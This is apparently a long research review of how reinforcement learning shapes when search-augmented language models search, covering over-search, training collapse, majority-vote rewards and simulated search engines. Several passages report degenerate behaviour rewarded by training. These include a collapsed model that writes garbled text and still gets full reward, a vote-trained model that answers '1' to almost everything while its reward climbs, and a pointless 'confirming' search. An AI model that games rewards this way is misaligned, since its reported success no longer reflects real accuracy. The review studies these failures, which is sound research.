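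In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found frequent over-search. Their version of Search-R1, trained from the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, searched on 82.8% of the questions it could answer from memory. Separately, they found that 18.9% of its searches were redundant, meaning they came after the model had gathered enough evidence. By the same measures, the HiPRAG agent searched on every question it could answer from memory, and 19.5% of its searches were redundant. An agent's over-search rate can therefore be among the lowest by one measure and 100% by another.

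Tang and colleagues also followed a model through training with outcome rewards alone. The share of rollouts with no search fell almost to zero by step 50, while the share of redundant searches rose to about half. The searching agent in *MultiAgent-OPD* did the opposite and stopped searching altogether. Tang and colleagues' model also became able to answer more of the questions without searching, from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so a search that was necessary early in training could be needless later.

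### Faulty rollouts and wrong answers

Some faults are visible without any test of what the model knows. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, an exact-match reward and a Wikipedia retriever. They then looked for three faults in the rollouts:

- **No search:** the model answers from memory without using the tool.
- **Duplicate queries:** the model sends the same query more than once.
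- **Invalid searches:** the model writes broken tags or a meaningless query, such as a blank space.

At least one of these faults appeared in 23.36% of the smaller model's rollouts. This total mixes different problems, since skipping a search can be under-search, repeating a query is over-search, and a broken tag is neither.

The smaller model's exact-match score was 19.78% in faulty rollouts and 52.04% in clean ones. Its search recall, the share of questions for which the retrieved text contained the right answer, was 43.23% in faulty rollouts and 64.48% in clean ones. The larger model had wider gaps, with exact match of 17.4% in faulty rollouts and 56.90% in clean ones, and search recall of 37.43% and 67.92%. However, it made these faults less often, and the published figures imply that about 11% of its rollouts were faulty.

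These gaps don't show that the faults caused the wrong answers, because a hard question can produce both. If the first search finds nothing useful, a model is more likely to repeat its query and more likely to answer wrongly. Comparing faulty and clean rollouts of the same question would be a fairer test. Part of the gap in search recall also comes from how recall is measured, since a rollout without a search retrieves nothing and so has zero recall even when its answer is right.

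The exact-match figures also seem inconsistent. If the 23.36% of rollouts that are faulty score 19.78% and the rest score 52.04%, the average is 44.5%, but Wang and colleagues report an overall exact match of 36.0%. The recall figures do average to the reported 59.5%. If the overall exact-match score and the score for faulty rollouts are both right, clean rollouts scored about 41%, and the gap is 21 points instead of 32.

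Another result from the same paper suggests that removing the faults wouldn't close the gap. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for the faults to the first stage of a new training method. The share of rollouts with faults after that stage fell from 14.6% to 5.1%, but the finished model averaged 34.7%, compared with 36.3% without the penalty. Two thirds of the smaller model's failed retrievals, and four fifths of the larger one's, also came from rollouts with none of the three faults.

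### Model size, training questions and algorithm

A May 2026 comparison of 16 retrained versions of Search-R1 helps explain why the findings differ. The versions cover two sizes of Qwen2.5, two training algorithms (PPO and GRPO) and two sets of training questions (NQ and HotpotQA). Half started from base models, which are trained only to continue text, and half from models also trained to follow instructions. The table shows the average number of searches per question at each version's best-scoring point in training.

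| Starting model | Single-hop tests | Multi-hop tests | Extra searches on multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base (4 versions) | 0.99 to 1.01 | 0.99 to 1.02 | None |
| 3B instruction-tuned (4 versions) | 1.00 to 2.24 | 1.00 to 2.78 | 0 to 0.60 |
| 7B, both kinds (8 versions) | 1.29 to 2.03 | 1.98 to 2.87 | 0.62 to 0.87 |

All four of the 3-billion-parameter base models and one of the instruction-tuned models made one search regardless of the question. All the larger models adjusted how much they searched to suit the question, but only slightly.

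One search is often enough for a single-hop question. *AutoSearch* (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter model with a fixed number of searches. Accuracy on NQ, a mostly single-hop benchmark, was close to its best after one search, while accuracy on Bamboogle, a multi-hop benchmark, improved up to three searches and then declined. A model that always searches once therefore searches about the right amount on NQ but too little on many multi-hop questions.

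The small base models' habit may come more from trouble with the format than from a preference for memory. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, added a small reward for using the tags correctly. With PPO, the 3-billion-parameter base model's score rose from 8.8% to 32.3% on Bamboogle and from 4.9% to 15.0% on MuSiQue, both multi-hop tests, but by only about two points on each single-hop test. They think the reward helps because base models are weak at following instructions. They don't link the benefit to the number of searches, but one would expect larger gains on multi-hop questions if the model had previously been limited to one search.

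The training questions had a smaller effect in the 2026 comparison. Models trained on HotpotQA made about 0.2 more searches per question than those trained on NQ, on both single-hop and multi-hop tests. Multi-hop training seems to have taught them to search slightly more in general rather than to recognise which questions needed more searching.

The choice of algorithm mattered more. The models had a limit of three searches. With PPO, the number of searches generally rose towards this limit during training, and two of the larger models went past it, to about four, by putting more than one query in a turn. With GRPO, the number usually levelled off below two.

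Telling a model its limit brought it closer to two searches, whether it had been making more or fewer. One instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO went from 3.98 searches to 1.80, while one trained with GRPO went from 1.14 to 1.58. The PPO model's average score also fell from 40.3% to 32.9%, so many of its extra searches had probably been useful, although this is only one pair of runs.

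### When training collapses

Most of the retrained models eventually collapsed. Their scores and search counts typically peaked within the first 50 to 200 training steps and later crashed, and many stopped writing valid search tags. A model that stops searching may therefore have broken down rather than learned to rely on memory. The agent in *MultiAgent-OPD* is different because its system kept producing reports and answers after the searches stopped.

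A collapse may not show in the score for some time. When asked who Jared Kushner's father-in-law is, one model began reasoning in English, then drifted into fragments of computer code and half a dozen writing systems. After four invalid attempts, it answered "Donald Trump" and received the full reward. In the same run, 88 correct answers came with this kind of text.

Researchers usually test a model from before the collapse, as Wang and colleagues did. The audits above therefore describe models at or near their best, and longer training could change the results.

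The starting model can also make collapse more likely. In their follow-up study, Jin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained for reasoning. Early in training, it rarely managed to start a search, so it had few successful searches to learn from. With PPO it slowly learned to search and reached an average of 34.4%, but with GRPO it collapsed and scored 10.0%. The general-purpose base model of the same size reached 43.4% with PPO and 42.0% with GRPO.

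### Training with a broken retriever

Jin and colleagues tested more directly what makes a model search by training the general-purpose model with PPO and several retrievers, one of which returned random passages. With random passages, the model quickly stopped searching. With BM25, an older method that matches keywords and finds less, it searched more and more, apparently to compensate for poor results. With E5, a stronger method that matches by meaning, it settled on a moderate number of searches. Average exact match was 24.1% with random passages, 35.2% with BM25 and 43.0% with the best version of E5.

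Random passages are both useless and misleading, and the 2026 comparison separated these effects by using two broken retrievers. One returned three unrelated documents for every query, and the other returned nothing. The reward didn't penalize searching, so an empty result only used up some of the model's limited turns.

All three models tested (3-billion-parameter base models) went from about 1.1 searches per question to zero within roughly 150 steps of training with random documents.

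When every search came back empty, none of the models learned to stop in this way. Base models trained on HotpotQA stayed at about one search. A base model trained on NQ with PPO went from about 1.1 searches to 3.2. The instruction-tuned version reached 4.5 before its run collapsed. With GRPO instead of PPO, it stayed at about one search until that run collapsed too.

The reward explains the difference. Random documents lead a model to wrong answers, so rollouts that skip the search succeed more often and training reinforces skipping. Empty results leave the answers about as good as before, so training does little to discourage searching. It is less clear why some models searched more, but the number of searches may have drifted because it had little effect on the reward. These results come from a few runs with small models, but the result for random documents agrees with what Jin and colleagues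 found in a larger model.

The same reasoning explains how one training method can produce both over-search and under-search. If a model can already recall a fact correctly, looking it up usually doesn't change the answer, so an outcome reward does little to discourage the search. If a model recalls a fact incorrectly and answers without searching, training can correct this only if some rollouts search and get a better answer. When every rollout in a GRPO group gives the same wrong answer without searching, the model learns nothing from the question.

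## Why would rewarding right answers teach a model to rely on memory?

An outcome reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so training favours whichever way of answering succeeds more often at the time. For a model that is still bad at searching, that may be memory. This follows from how the reward works, but it is less certain that it explains the models that stopped after one query, because Fan and colleagues changed several things at once when they trained them. Agents trained with a similar reward and a good retriever usually learn to search more.

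### The same reward for remembered and found answers

Suppose a model attempts a question 20 times, ten times from memory and ten times with a search. It is right 60% of the time from memory but only 50% of the time when it searches, because it writes clumsy queries and misreads some of the results. With practice, its accuracy when searching would rise to 80%.

Eleven of the 20 rollouts are right, so the mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. GRPO gives every right rollout an advantage of about +0.90 and every wrong one about −1.11, whether or not it included a search. The advantages average +0.10 over the memory rollouts and −0.10 over the searching ones, so the update makes searching slightly less likely, even though searching would eventually be the better policy. If the model were already right 80% of the time when it searched, the averages would be −0.22 for memory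 and +0.22 for searching.

The model can only get that practice by searching. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that search, $s$ and $m$ the success rates with search and from memory, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If the model makes a simple choice between searching and not searching, the first-order push towards searching is

$$p(1-p)\,\frac{s-m}{\sigma}$$

The sign depends on whether searching currently beats memory. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears because GRPO can compare searching with memory only when it has rollouts of both kinds. When only 5% of rollouts search, the push is weak even if searching has become the better choice. If searching succeeds 80% of the time and memory 60%, the push is less than a fifth as strong as it would be with an even split. A group of eight rollouts also has a two-thirds chance of containing no searches, in which case it provides no comparison.

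Training also improves the model's searches, because it reinforces the ones that lead to right answers. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model gets good at searching before it nearly stops searching. The example can't show which happens first, and its 60% and 50% figures are invented.

The table shows exact match in per cent for two 3-billion-parameter models in Lin and colleagues' *AdaSearch* experiments. The "Search before" scores come from a single automatic retrieval, so they only approximate how well an untrained agent would do by running its own searches.

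| Model and test | Memory before | Search before | Memory after | Search after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, all seven tests | 19.1 | 25.7 | 23.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Bamboogle | 24.0 | 8.0 | 23.2 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, all seven tests | 22.0 | 23.4 | 29.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Bamboogle | 35.2 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 42.4 |

Bamboogle resembles the invented example, because answering from memory scored much higher at the start and searching scored higher after training. But across all seven tests taken together, retrieval scored higher from the beginning, so a reward for right answers would mostly have favoured searching, and both trained agents did search on nearly every question. In the broken-retriever experiments, by contrast, random documents drove the number of searches to zero. Rewarding right answers can therefore teach a model either to search or to rely on memory, depending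 on how good the search results are compared with its memory.

### What self-search can and cannot add

In self-search, the model generates the search results with the same weights it uses to answer, so the results follow the model's own distribution. This lets Fan and colleagues simplify their training objective by removing the results as a separate input.

The same fact limits what a query can achieve. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $\theta$ the weights, $x$ the question and $T$ everything the model writes. Then

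$$I(W;\, T \mid \theta, x) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Given the weights and the question, the only other influence on the text is random sampling, which has nothing to do with where a singer was born. Ten invented results contain no more evidence about her birthplace than the weights did before the first one.

Writing can still help a model use what it knows. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, models did 6.9% worse on average at recalling facts when forced to leave their reasoning blank. Self-search may help more than reasoning alone. Fan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B to reason step by step without writing queries and results, and it averaged 26.5%, compared with 35.2% for self-search. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 38.6% and 43.1%. Writing a query such as "Britney Spears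 birthplace" may help a model recall a fact that it did not recall from the original question, which was about a perfume.

But more queries don't necessarily mean more recall. Fan and colleagues gave untrained models up to ten rounds of self-search and found that spending the same number of tokens on fresh attempts worked better. In the rollouts they print from trained models, some queries only repeat what the model has already written. Asked whether Aryeh Ben-Eliezer, an Israeli politician, is older than Jason Pociask, an American football player, one model writes that Ben-Eliezer was born on 15 October 1937, though he was born in 1913. It then searches for his birth year, writes the same wrong date again and describes it as confirmed. The final answer is right, so the whole rollout, including the pointless check, earns the full reward.

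Training with an answer key gives the model some outside information, because the reward depends on whether each attempt was right. When the model writes its own search results and the reward comes from a vote among its own answers, the only outside information is in the questions.

### Rewards for agreement

Test-time reinforcement learning rewards every rollout that gives the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Zuo and colleagues find the most common of 64 answers to a question and train on 32 of those 64.

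In an example with eight rollouts on the Curious question, five end with the answer "Houston", two with the correct "McComb, Mississippi", and one with "Kentwood, Louisiana", the town where Spears grew up.

| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage by vote | Advantage by answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| McComb, Mississippi | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| Kentwood, Louisiana | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

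If the model had looked the singer up only in the two correct rollouts, the vote would penalize each of them more than it rewarded each of the others. Training would then make searching less likely, even though searching had led to the right answer. Under this vote, a search that finds new information can be rewarded only if most of the other rollouts find the same thing.

Fan and colleagues' models had no outside results during this training, so another query could not bring in a new fact. It could still change the answer, because each invented result might lead the model away from the majority answer. If each result had a 10% chance of doing so, a figure made up for illustration, 90% of rollouts with one search would stay with the majority, but only 73% of those with three. Training would then reward stopping after one query. This is a conjecture. Further queries might equally bring stray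 rollouts back to the majority answer, and Fan and colleagues don't report how agreement varied with the number of searches.

A wrong label does less harm when the wrong answers are scattered. On AIME problems, Zuo and colleagues found that 37% of the voted labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were right. The most common answer made up 16.6% of the attempts, so most wrong answers differed from the wrong label and correctly received no reward. In the Curious example, only the Kentwood rollout gets the correct reward.

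A model's wrong answers may match each other more often on factual questions than on math problems, because many of its guesses will be the same famous name. *Beyond Reasoning* found that taking the most common of 32 answers improved factual accuracy only marginally, which fits Fan and colleagues' suspicion that models repeat the same errors.

### Do wrong votes add up or cancel out?

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, rewarding a model's most likely answer to a single question drives that answer's probability towards 1, even if that answer is wrong.

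*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained by majority vote ended up answering "1" to almost every problem. Over the last 50 training steps, its reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems for which "1" was correct. When the researchers stopped training from directly reinforcing the answer tokens, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained with answer keys, which is good evidence that rewarding the popular answer itself caused the collapse. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the same general pattern of early improvement followed by collapse.

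But a model trains on many questions at once, and errors on different questions may cancel out. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the weight changes that votes and answer keys produced on the same mathematics rollouts. Across five models, the two changes pointed in the same direction on average, within measurement error. A question's own rollouts accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch for one model, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, yet the update made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

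The mistakes cancel out only if they are unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction, with a cosine similarity of about 1. When they used response length to choose which 20% to reverse, the similarity fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% this way, it was slightly negative, so training would have pushed the model the wrong way.

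Several features of Fan and colleagues' training make cancellation less likely. Each update used only eight questions, whereas Wilson and colleagues estimate that the signal shared between questions starts to dominate at around 37 to 50. Training also repeated the same questions up to 80 times, and Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do badly when a model revisits questions until its errors accumulate. If rollouts with one search agree more often on most questions, the reward for stopping early also adds up across the batch. This reasoning extrapolates from mathematics, since Wilson and colleagues didn't test factual questions or search agents.

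Their own results also show that, over a longer run, training by vote helped less than training with answer keys. They measured how often the most common of 64 answers was right on a mathematics test. Training by vote raised this from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with answer keys raised it to 84.5%.

### Questions the model has already read about

The more training questions a model can already answer from memory, the less it can gain by searching. Fan and colleagues trained their answer-key models on NQ and HotpotQA, both built from Wikipedia, and their other four question-answering tests also draw mainly on Wikipedia. Developers routinely include Wikipedia in the text their models learn from, so these models had probably already been trained on many of the relevant articles, and perhaps on some of the questions and answers too.

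*Beyond Reasoning* measured how many questions three models could already answer without tools or written reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 63.5% of TriviaQA questions, 30.2% of NQ, 23.5% of PopQA and 5.4% of SimpleQA. Qwen2.5-7B answered 49.4%, 21.4%, 17.0% and 4.2%. For more than half of the TriviaQA questions, searching could not have raised the Llama model's reward, but it could have helped with nearly every SimpleQA question. We can't tell from these scores whether a model had read the relevant article or seen the question itself, but the effect on the reward is the same.

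Familiar questions alone don't make a model stop searching. Lin and colleagues' agents searched on nearly every TriviaQA question, even though models trained without search scored 44.9% and 54.6% on that benchmark. An outcome reward barely discourages needless searches, so the model can keep a search habit it learned on other questions.

### Reinforcement learning also improves memory

Training can raise a model's success rate from memory. *Beyond Reasoning* used GRPO to train models to answer factual questions directly. It excluded test questions about facts covered in training, so the models couldn't improve just by memorising the training answers. Accuracy on NQ rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 34.6% to 49.6% for the largest model tested, which has 72 billion parameters. The average relative gain across three models and three tests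 was about 27%.

Most of this improvement came from better access to facts already in the weights. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question before training and looked at the questions the model got wrong when it gave its single most likely answer. If the correct answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in the sample, training fixed about 52% of those mistakes. If it had never appeared, training fixed only 6% to 13%. With 256 attempts per question, the untrained models nearly caught up with the trained ones. On SimpleQA, where the models knew very little before training, none of the three models' scores changed by more than a point.

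A search agent may therefore also get better at answering from memory during training, which would raise the accuracy that searching has to beat. The improvement may be smaller in practice, because many search agents are trained with exact match, which gives no reward for right answers in slightly different words. In *Beyond Reasoning*, this left the models with fewer successes to learn from, and NQ accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points, compared with 13 to 16 when a second language model judged the answers. Even so, Lin and colleagues' exact-match training raised Llama-3.2-3B's average score from memory by 7.6 points.

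Another result makes the success of majority voting on factual questions more puzzling. In *Beyond Reasoning*, the most useful training questions were those the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain, because the model occasionally answered them correctly during training and the reward reinforced those answers. Under majority voting, a correct answer that appears once in 32 attempts almost always loses, and the rollout that produced it is penalized. If Fan and colleagues' models did learn to recall such facts, the improvement must have come mainly from other questions.

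### Other explanations

The two vote-trained models that Fan and colleagues tested with live search were small. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same models searched more after training with answer keys, but small models could be more susceptible to the effects of voting.

Fan and colleagues' prompt allows the model to answer directly if it needs no further knowledge, but this permission doesn't explain why only some models skip the search. The agents trained with answer keys had the same permission, as did Jin and colleagues' agent, which searched every time in Lin and colleagues' test.

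A format reward can discourage searching, because every extra query is another chance to leave out a tag or a block of results. Fan and colleagues report that the number of searches and the length of responses both fell early in training with answer keys, as the models adapted to the required format. The number of searches rose again in some of their models, so the effect can be temporary.

This effect could last longer with voting, because GRPO magnifies small differences in format when all the answers earn the same reward. Suppose all 32 rollouts agree on an answer, but one, with several searches, has a missing tag. If the format reward has the same weight as in Fan and colleagues' main method, the faulty rollout earns 0.9 and the others earn 1. GRPO then gives the faulty rollout an advantage of −5.6, the same as it would get for being the only wrong answer. The more often a model's answers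 all agree, the more of its training comes from such differences in format. Simple rollouts would then be safer, though Fan and colleagues didn't publish the data on format errors needed to check this.

**Saving effort.** A model might also avoid searching to save effort, although the reward doesn't penalize searches or tokens. Training by majority vote can shorten responses. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, its average response fell from 2,339 to 624 tokens on the easiest problems and from 1,751 to 985 on the hardest, while accuracy rose. But responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model probably often ran out of room before giving an answer. If so, shorter responses would have received higher rewards simply because they finished.

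A general preference for less work also doesn't fit well with the agents that learned to search on every question, even those they could answer from memory. Searching less is evidence that a model is deliberately saving effort only if the model also changes how often it searches when a search takes more or less effort.

### Telling the explanations apart

Comparing Fan and colleagues' two training methods can't isolate the cause because the methods differ in too many ways. Besides the changes already described, such as training on the test questions themselves, the researchers cut the batch size from 256 questions to 8 and halved the learning rate.

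A better experiment would start from the settings that produced the one-query habit and change one thing at a time. It would test each model with live search on new questions and count its searches throughout training.

| Possible cause | Change | Result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Use answer keys | More searches |
| Self-written results | Return real passages in training | More searches |
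| Familiar questions | Train on facts newer than the model | More searches |
| Model size | Train a larger model of the same family | More searches |
| The prompt | Require a search before any answer the model hasn't checked | More searches on multi-hop questions |
| The format reward | Have the program insert the tags | More searches |
| Saving effort | State that searches are free, or expensive | Searches follow the stated cost |

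Several causes may work together, so the most informative runs would combine the first two changes. If real passages make the model search more when answer keys determine the reward, but not when votes do, the reward for agreement is probably cancelling out the benefit of new information.

Researchers can also test the incentive argument within a single run. At regular intervals, they could have the model answer the same questions once from memory only and once with a compulsory search, as Lin and colleagues do with two separate prompts. If the argument is right, the share of rollouts that search should fall when memory scores higher under the training reward and rise when searching does. If the share keeps falling after searching has become clearly more successful, and enough rollouts still search to allow a comparison, something other than the reward for right answers is responsible.

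## How well can a language model imitate a search engine?

A language model can imitate a search engine well enough to train an agent that looks up short facts, at least when the real engine also returns only short extracts. Sun and colleagues showed this in May 2025 with ZeroSearch, in which a separate language model generates the search results during training. When tested on Google, their agents scored slightly higher than agents that had trained on Google. However, the simulator's prompt contains the correct answer to each question, and the simulated results have no web pages for an agent to open.

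### Building the simulator

The easiest way to simulate a search engine is to ask a language model to write search results. Sun and colleagues found that these differ noticeably in style from real ones, so they fine-tuned the simulator on real examples. They had a language model answer questions using a real search engine, searching as often as it needed, and collected its queries and the documents the search engine returned. A language model then judged each document separately, labelling it "useful" if it contained enough information to answer the query and "noisy" if it didn't.

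They used these examples to fine-tune three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, to write both useful and noisy documents. They prompt the simulator to act as the Google search engine and write five documents of about 30 words each. Changing "useful" to "noisy" in the prompt changes the quality of the documents. The prompt also includes the agent's query, the question the agent is working on and the correct answer, so that the simulator can write about facts it doesn't know. The simulator's weights stay fixed while the agent trains.

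The example results in the paper look real, but much of their content is made up. For the query "Tour de France 2018 second place", the useful results correctly put Tom Dumoulin second, but they put Geraint Thomas, who won the race, third. The noisy results are also about cycling but never mention Dumoulin. The simulator can reliably supply the one fact given in its prompt, but it makes up many of the surrounding details.

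### Making the results worse during training

Sun and colleagues make the results less reliable as training goes on. If $t$ is the fraction of training completed, the probability that the simulator writes noisy documents is

$$p(t) = p_{\text{start}} + (p_{\text{end}} - p_{\text{start}})\,\frac{4^{t} - 1}{3}$$

so the noise rises slowly at first and faster later. For the 7-billion-parameter agents, the probability goes from 0 at the start to 0.75 at the end. A quarter of the way through training, the probability is (1.414 − 1) / 3 × 0.75, or about 10%. Halfway through it is (2 − 1) / 3 × 0.75, or 25%, and at three quarters it is (2.828 − 1) / 3 × 0.75, or about 46%. The range is 0 to 0.25 for the smaller Qwen agents and 0.25 to 0.5 for the Llama ones.

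Noise rises during training so that the agent can learn the format and the basic task from good results before it has to cope with bad ones. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained two agents with the noise fixed at 50%. Average exact match fell from 34.5% to 32.6% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 36.1% to 34.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. But the rising schedule also produces less noise overall, averaging about 10% across training for the Qwen agent and 35% for the Llama agent. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of starting with good results from the benefit of less noise overall.

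Agents trained this way can learn to search more. The number of turns Llama-3.2-3B took fell sharply early in training, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the agent dropping redundant steps as it learned the format. The number then rose along with the reward and levelled off. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents trained by majority vote tended to make only one query. The source of the search results may help explain the difference. Unlike self-search, a simulator with the answer in its prompt can supply facts that the agent doesn't know, so searching should help from early in training.

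### Simulated engines compared with Google

Sun and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with six simulators and with Google, then tested every version on Google. The table gives each version's average exact match, in per cent, over the usual seven tests.

| Size of simulator | Prompted only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| 7 billion | 31.4 | 33.5 |
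| 14 billion | 31.5 | 34.5 |

The model scored 8.8% before training and 32.8% after training with Google. Training with even the worst simulator produced most of that gain. Fine-tuning the simulator improved results at every size, and the agent trained with the best simulator scored 1.7 points higher than the one trained with Google.

That lead is too small to show that the simulator is better. The scores are consistent with 500 questions on each of six tests and 72 on Bamboogle. If those counts are right, the simulator-trained agent answered 52 more of the 3,072 questions correctly. If the two agents' answers were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to +4.2 points. The interval is probably somewhat narrower because both agents answered the same questions.

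The interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, and Sun and colleagues report only one run for each engine. Other training choices changed the score about as much as the choice of engine did. Sun and colleagues used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, for the main comparison. The simulator-trained agent scored 33.2% with GRPO and 32.7% with PPO, and the PPO score was just below that of the Google-trained agent. The simulator-trained agent also scored just below the Google-trained one when the noise was fixed at 50%.

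Sun and colleagues provided better evidence by repeating the comparison with base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Training with the simulator gave higher scores in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. If the two kinds of training were equally good, that would happen about once in 64 tries. However, the six comparisons share their test questions, and the noise ranges differ by model family, which suggests some tuning that wasn't possible with Google. It seems safe to conclude that a good simulator trained these agents about as well as Google did.

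That conclusion applies to a narrow kind of search, in which every agent read five short results per query and had no tool for opening a page.

### The answer in the prompt

Because the simulator's prompt contains the correct answer, a poor query can still return it. Suppose an agent working on the Curious question searches for "famous singer's home town". Google couldn't identify the singer from that query. The simulator's prompt contains the whole question and "McComb, Mississippi", and if it also contains the word "useful", the simulator may well write about a singer born in McComb. The agent would then get the full reward for a query that wouldn't work on the web.

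This may weaken the incentive to write good queries, though Sun and colleagues don't test whether it does. The noise schedule could weaken it further, because the probability of noisy results depends on the training step and not on the query. If the program makes a new random choice for each query about whether to return noisy results, an agent that repeats a failed query word for word will often succeed the next time. A live engine would usually return much the same results both times.

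A simulator doesn't have to work this way. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) tests agents with a simulator whose prompt forbids revealing anything the query didn't ask for. One example in the prompt is a question about the spot on the second biggest planet in the solar system. If the agent searches only for the second biggest planet, the simulated document should describe the planet without mentioning the spot.

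There is also good evidence that the leak does limited harm. In the tests, Sun and colleagues' agents had to write their own Google queries, and they did at least as well as agents trained with Google. In one printed example, an agent searches for the birthplace of Clara Novello's father and gets mostly irrelevant extracts. One of them identifies the father as Vincent Novello, so the agent searches for his birthplace and finds London. So training with the leak doesn't prevent an agent from learning to rewrite a query, although copying the question is often enough on the single-hop tests.

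*Search-GRT* (Kumar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used the correct answer differently. During training, it limited the agent's searches to the Wikipedia documents most similar to the known evidence. Where the dataset had no such evidence, it used the 300 documents most similar to the question and answer together. When tested on all of Wikipedia, the agent found documents containing the answer more often than an ordinary Search-R1 agent did, and average exact match on the multi-hop tests rose from 20.6% to 29.7%.

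This shows that help from the answer key can improve searching, but the help was weaker than in ZeroSearch. The agent's query still had to pick the right passages out of several hundred real ones, so its wording mattered. Some of the gain may also owe little to better queries. Kumar and colleagues' method raised the average over all seven tests by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter base model trained with PPO. Jin and colleagues gained 8.6 points with the same kind of agent just by rewarding correct use of the tags.

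### What the live web adds

In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using the live web. Each training step used 256 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and the model could make up to ten calls to search or browsing tools in each rollout. The practical problems they describe give a good idea of what a simulator like Sun and colleagues' leaves out.

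A live search engine chooses among existing pages, so changing a word in the query can change which ones appear, whereas a simulator writes new text to suit each query. Users of a live engine can also put a phrase in quotation marks or restrict a search to one site. Rousseau and colleagues found that an agent they had trained with a retriever that matches by meaning almost never used quotation marks, while GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, used them in about 30% of its queries, and in about half when the results were irrelevant.

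Training an agent with a different search engine from the one it will later use doesn't necessarily hurt its performance much. Jin and colleagues trained agents with three local retrievers, one that ranks passages by keywords and two that rank them by meaning, then tested all three agents with Google. The keyword-trained agent scored 49.6% on Bamboogle and the other two scored 52.8% and 56.0%, a gap of only eight questions between the best and worst. All three did much better with Google than with the retriever they had trained on.

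**Missing and blocked pages.** Websites often try to block automated visitors, and Zheng and colleagues found that some returned irrelevant content or didn't respond. Search providers also limit requests per second. The researchers used 50 servers to handle the traffic, retried failed requests and reused the results of any identical search from the previous seven days. These measures presumably hid many of the failures from the agent. Training on the live web therefore may not teach an agent much about pages that won't load.

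Two real pages may give different answers because one is outdated or wrong. In ZeroSearch, useful documents are meant to contain the correct answer and noisy ones to lack it, so the agent gets little deliberate practice at choosing between two plausible answers. Zheng and colleagues trained an agent that could encounter real disagreements, but they removed questions whose answers change over time, such as who currently runs Apple. That made the rewards more reliable but gave the agent less practice with outdated pages.

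Zheng and colleagues' search tool returned ten results, each with a title, an address and a short extract, and the agent had to choose which pages to open. A second model read each page in segments and either continued or stopped, on the assumption that if a page begins with irrelevant material, the rest is probably not worth reading. ZeroSearch's 30-word documents are only extracts, so its agents never have to choose which pages to open.

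One alternative is to store real pages. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that simulators such as ZeroSearch "sacrifice page-level fidelity". They collected about 32 million web pages from over a million sites and built local tools for searching and reading them. Training involved 73.2 million tool calls, which would have cost at least $51,000 at the lowest price for live search quoted earlier. Their 4-billion-parameter agent scored 71.3% on the text questions in GAIA with live tools. *REDSearcher* (2026) describes a similar collection of tens of millions of documents, designed to include all the evidence an agent needs along with plenty of distractions. Stored collections keep long pages, and the wording of a query affects the results, but the pages don't change or disappear during training as they can on the live web.

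Zheng and colleagues argue that training on the live web is a "fundamental requirement" for a capable research agent. Their agent answered 72.8% of Bamboogle questions correctly, as judged by a language model, compared with 65.6% for R1-Searcher, which had trained on local documents but could search online in the test. The gap is nine questions, and it can't be attributed to the training environment alone because the agents differed in many other ways. R1-Searcher's online searches covered only Wikipedia, and it had to summarise the first three pages instead of choosing what to read. Zheng and colleagues had also removed every training question that their starting model answered correctly from memory in any of ten attempts.

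Sun and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison and found no advantage for live results, but they used only short extracts. We can't tell from either comparison how much an agent gains from practising on real pages.

### How agents respond to unreliable documents

An agent that has mostly seen reliable search results may trust whatever it reads. Rousseau and colleagues tested 12 systems in July 2026 by replacing their search tools with a simulator that could produce untrustworthy, irrelevant or false documents. Untrustworthy documents were accurate but came from a known junk site and used sensational language. Irrelevant documents answered a different question. The researchers used 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of supporting documents.

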